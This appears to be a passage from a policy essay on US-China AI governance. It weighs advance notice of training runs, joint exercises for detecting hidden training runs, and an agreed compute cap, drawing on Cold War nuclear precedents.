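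Missile tests are an encouraging precedent for giving notice of training runs. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to warn each other before they launch long-range missiles, and in September 2024 China told the United States in advance about a test over the Pacific. But any country with the right satellites can see a launch, so keeping quiet about one would be pointless, whereas a state could quite possibly hide a training run. Notices would still be useful, because an unannounced run that came to light later would be clear evidence of bad faith. However, the leading country would reveal more than it learned, so Washington would be harder to persuade than Beijing.

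Joint tests of verification need much less trust. Engineers from both countries could take a small cluster to a neutral place, with ordinary models that contain no secrets. One team would hide a forbidden training run among permitted work, the other would try to find it, and then they would swap roles. The H200 would be a sensible chip to start with, since China can buy it legally and Kimpson has already measured how its power use changes during training. The American engineers would need their government to confirm that export law allowed the collaboration. The United States and the Soviet Union gained similar practice in verifying nuclear tests through a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988.

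A cap would require everything above, plus an agreed ceiling, a count of chips, inspectors in both countries and a decision on export controls. The easiest cap to negotiate would be slightly above the largest existing training runs, because nobody would have to stop anything at first. If the cap were $10^{27}$ FLOP, for instance, inspectors could learn their job at a few very large sites. Such a cap would not restrict models that already exist, and labs might treat the ceiling as a target, much as navies did with the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers.

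Taking these steps in order could also use up the time that a treaty is supposed to provide. The Senate approved the limit on nuclear tests 16 years after it was signed, whereas MIRI's staff and many others worry about the next few years. But the governments can work on several steps at once. Joint tests of verification require no agreed threshold or new reporting law, so engineers could begin them while diplomats were still negotiating which incidents should prompt a phone call.
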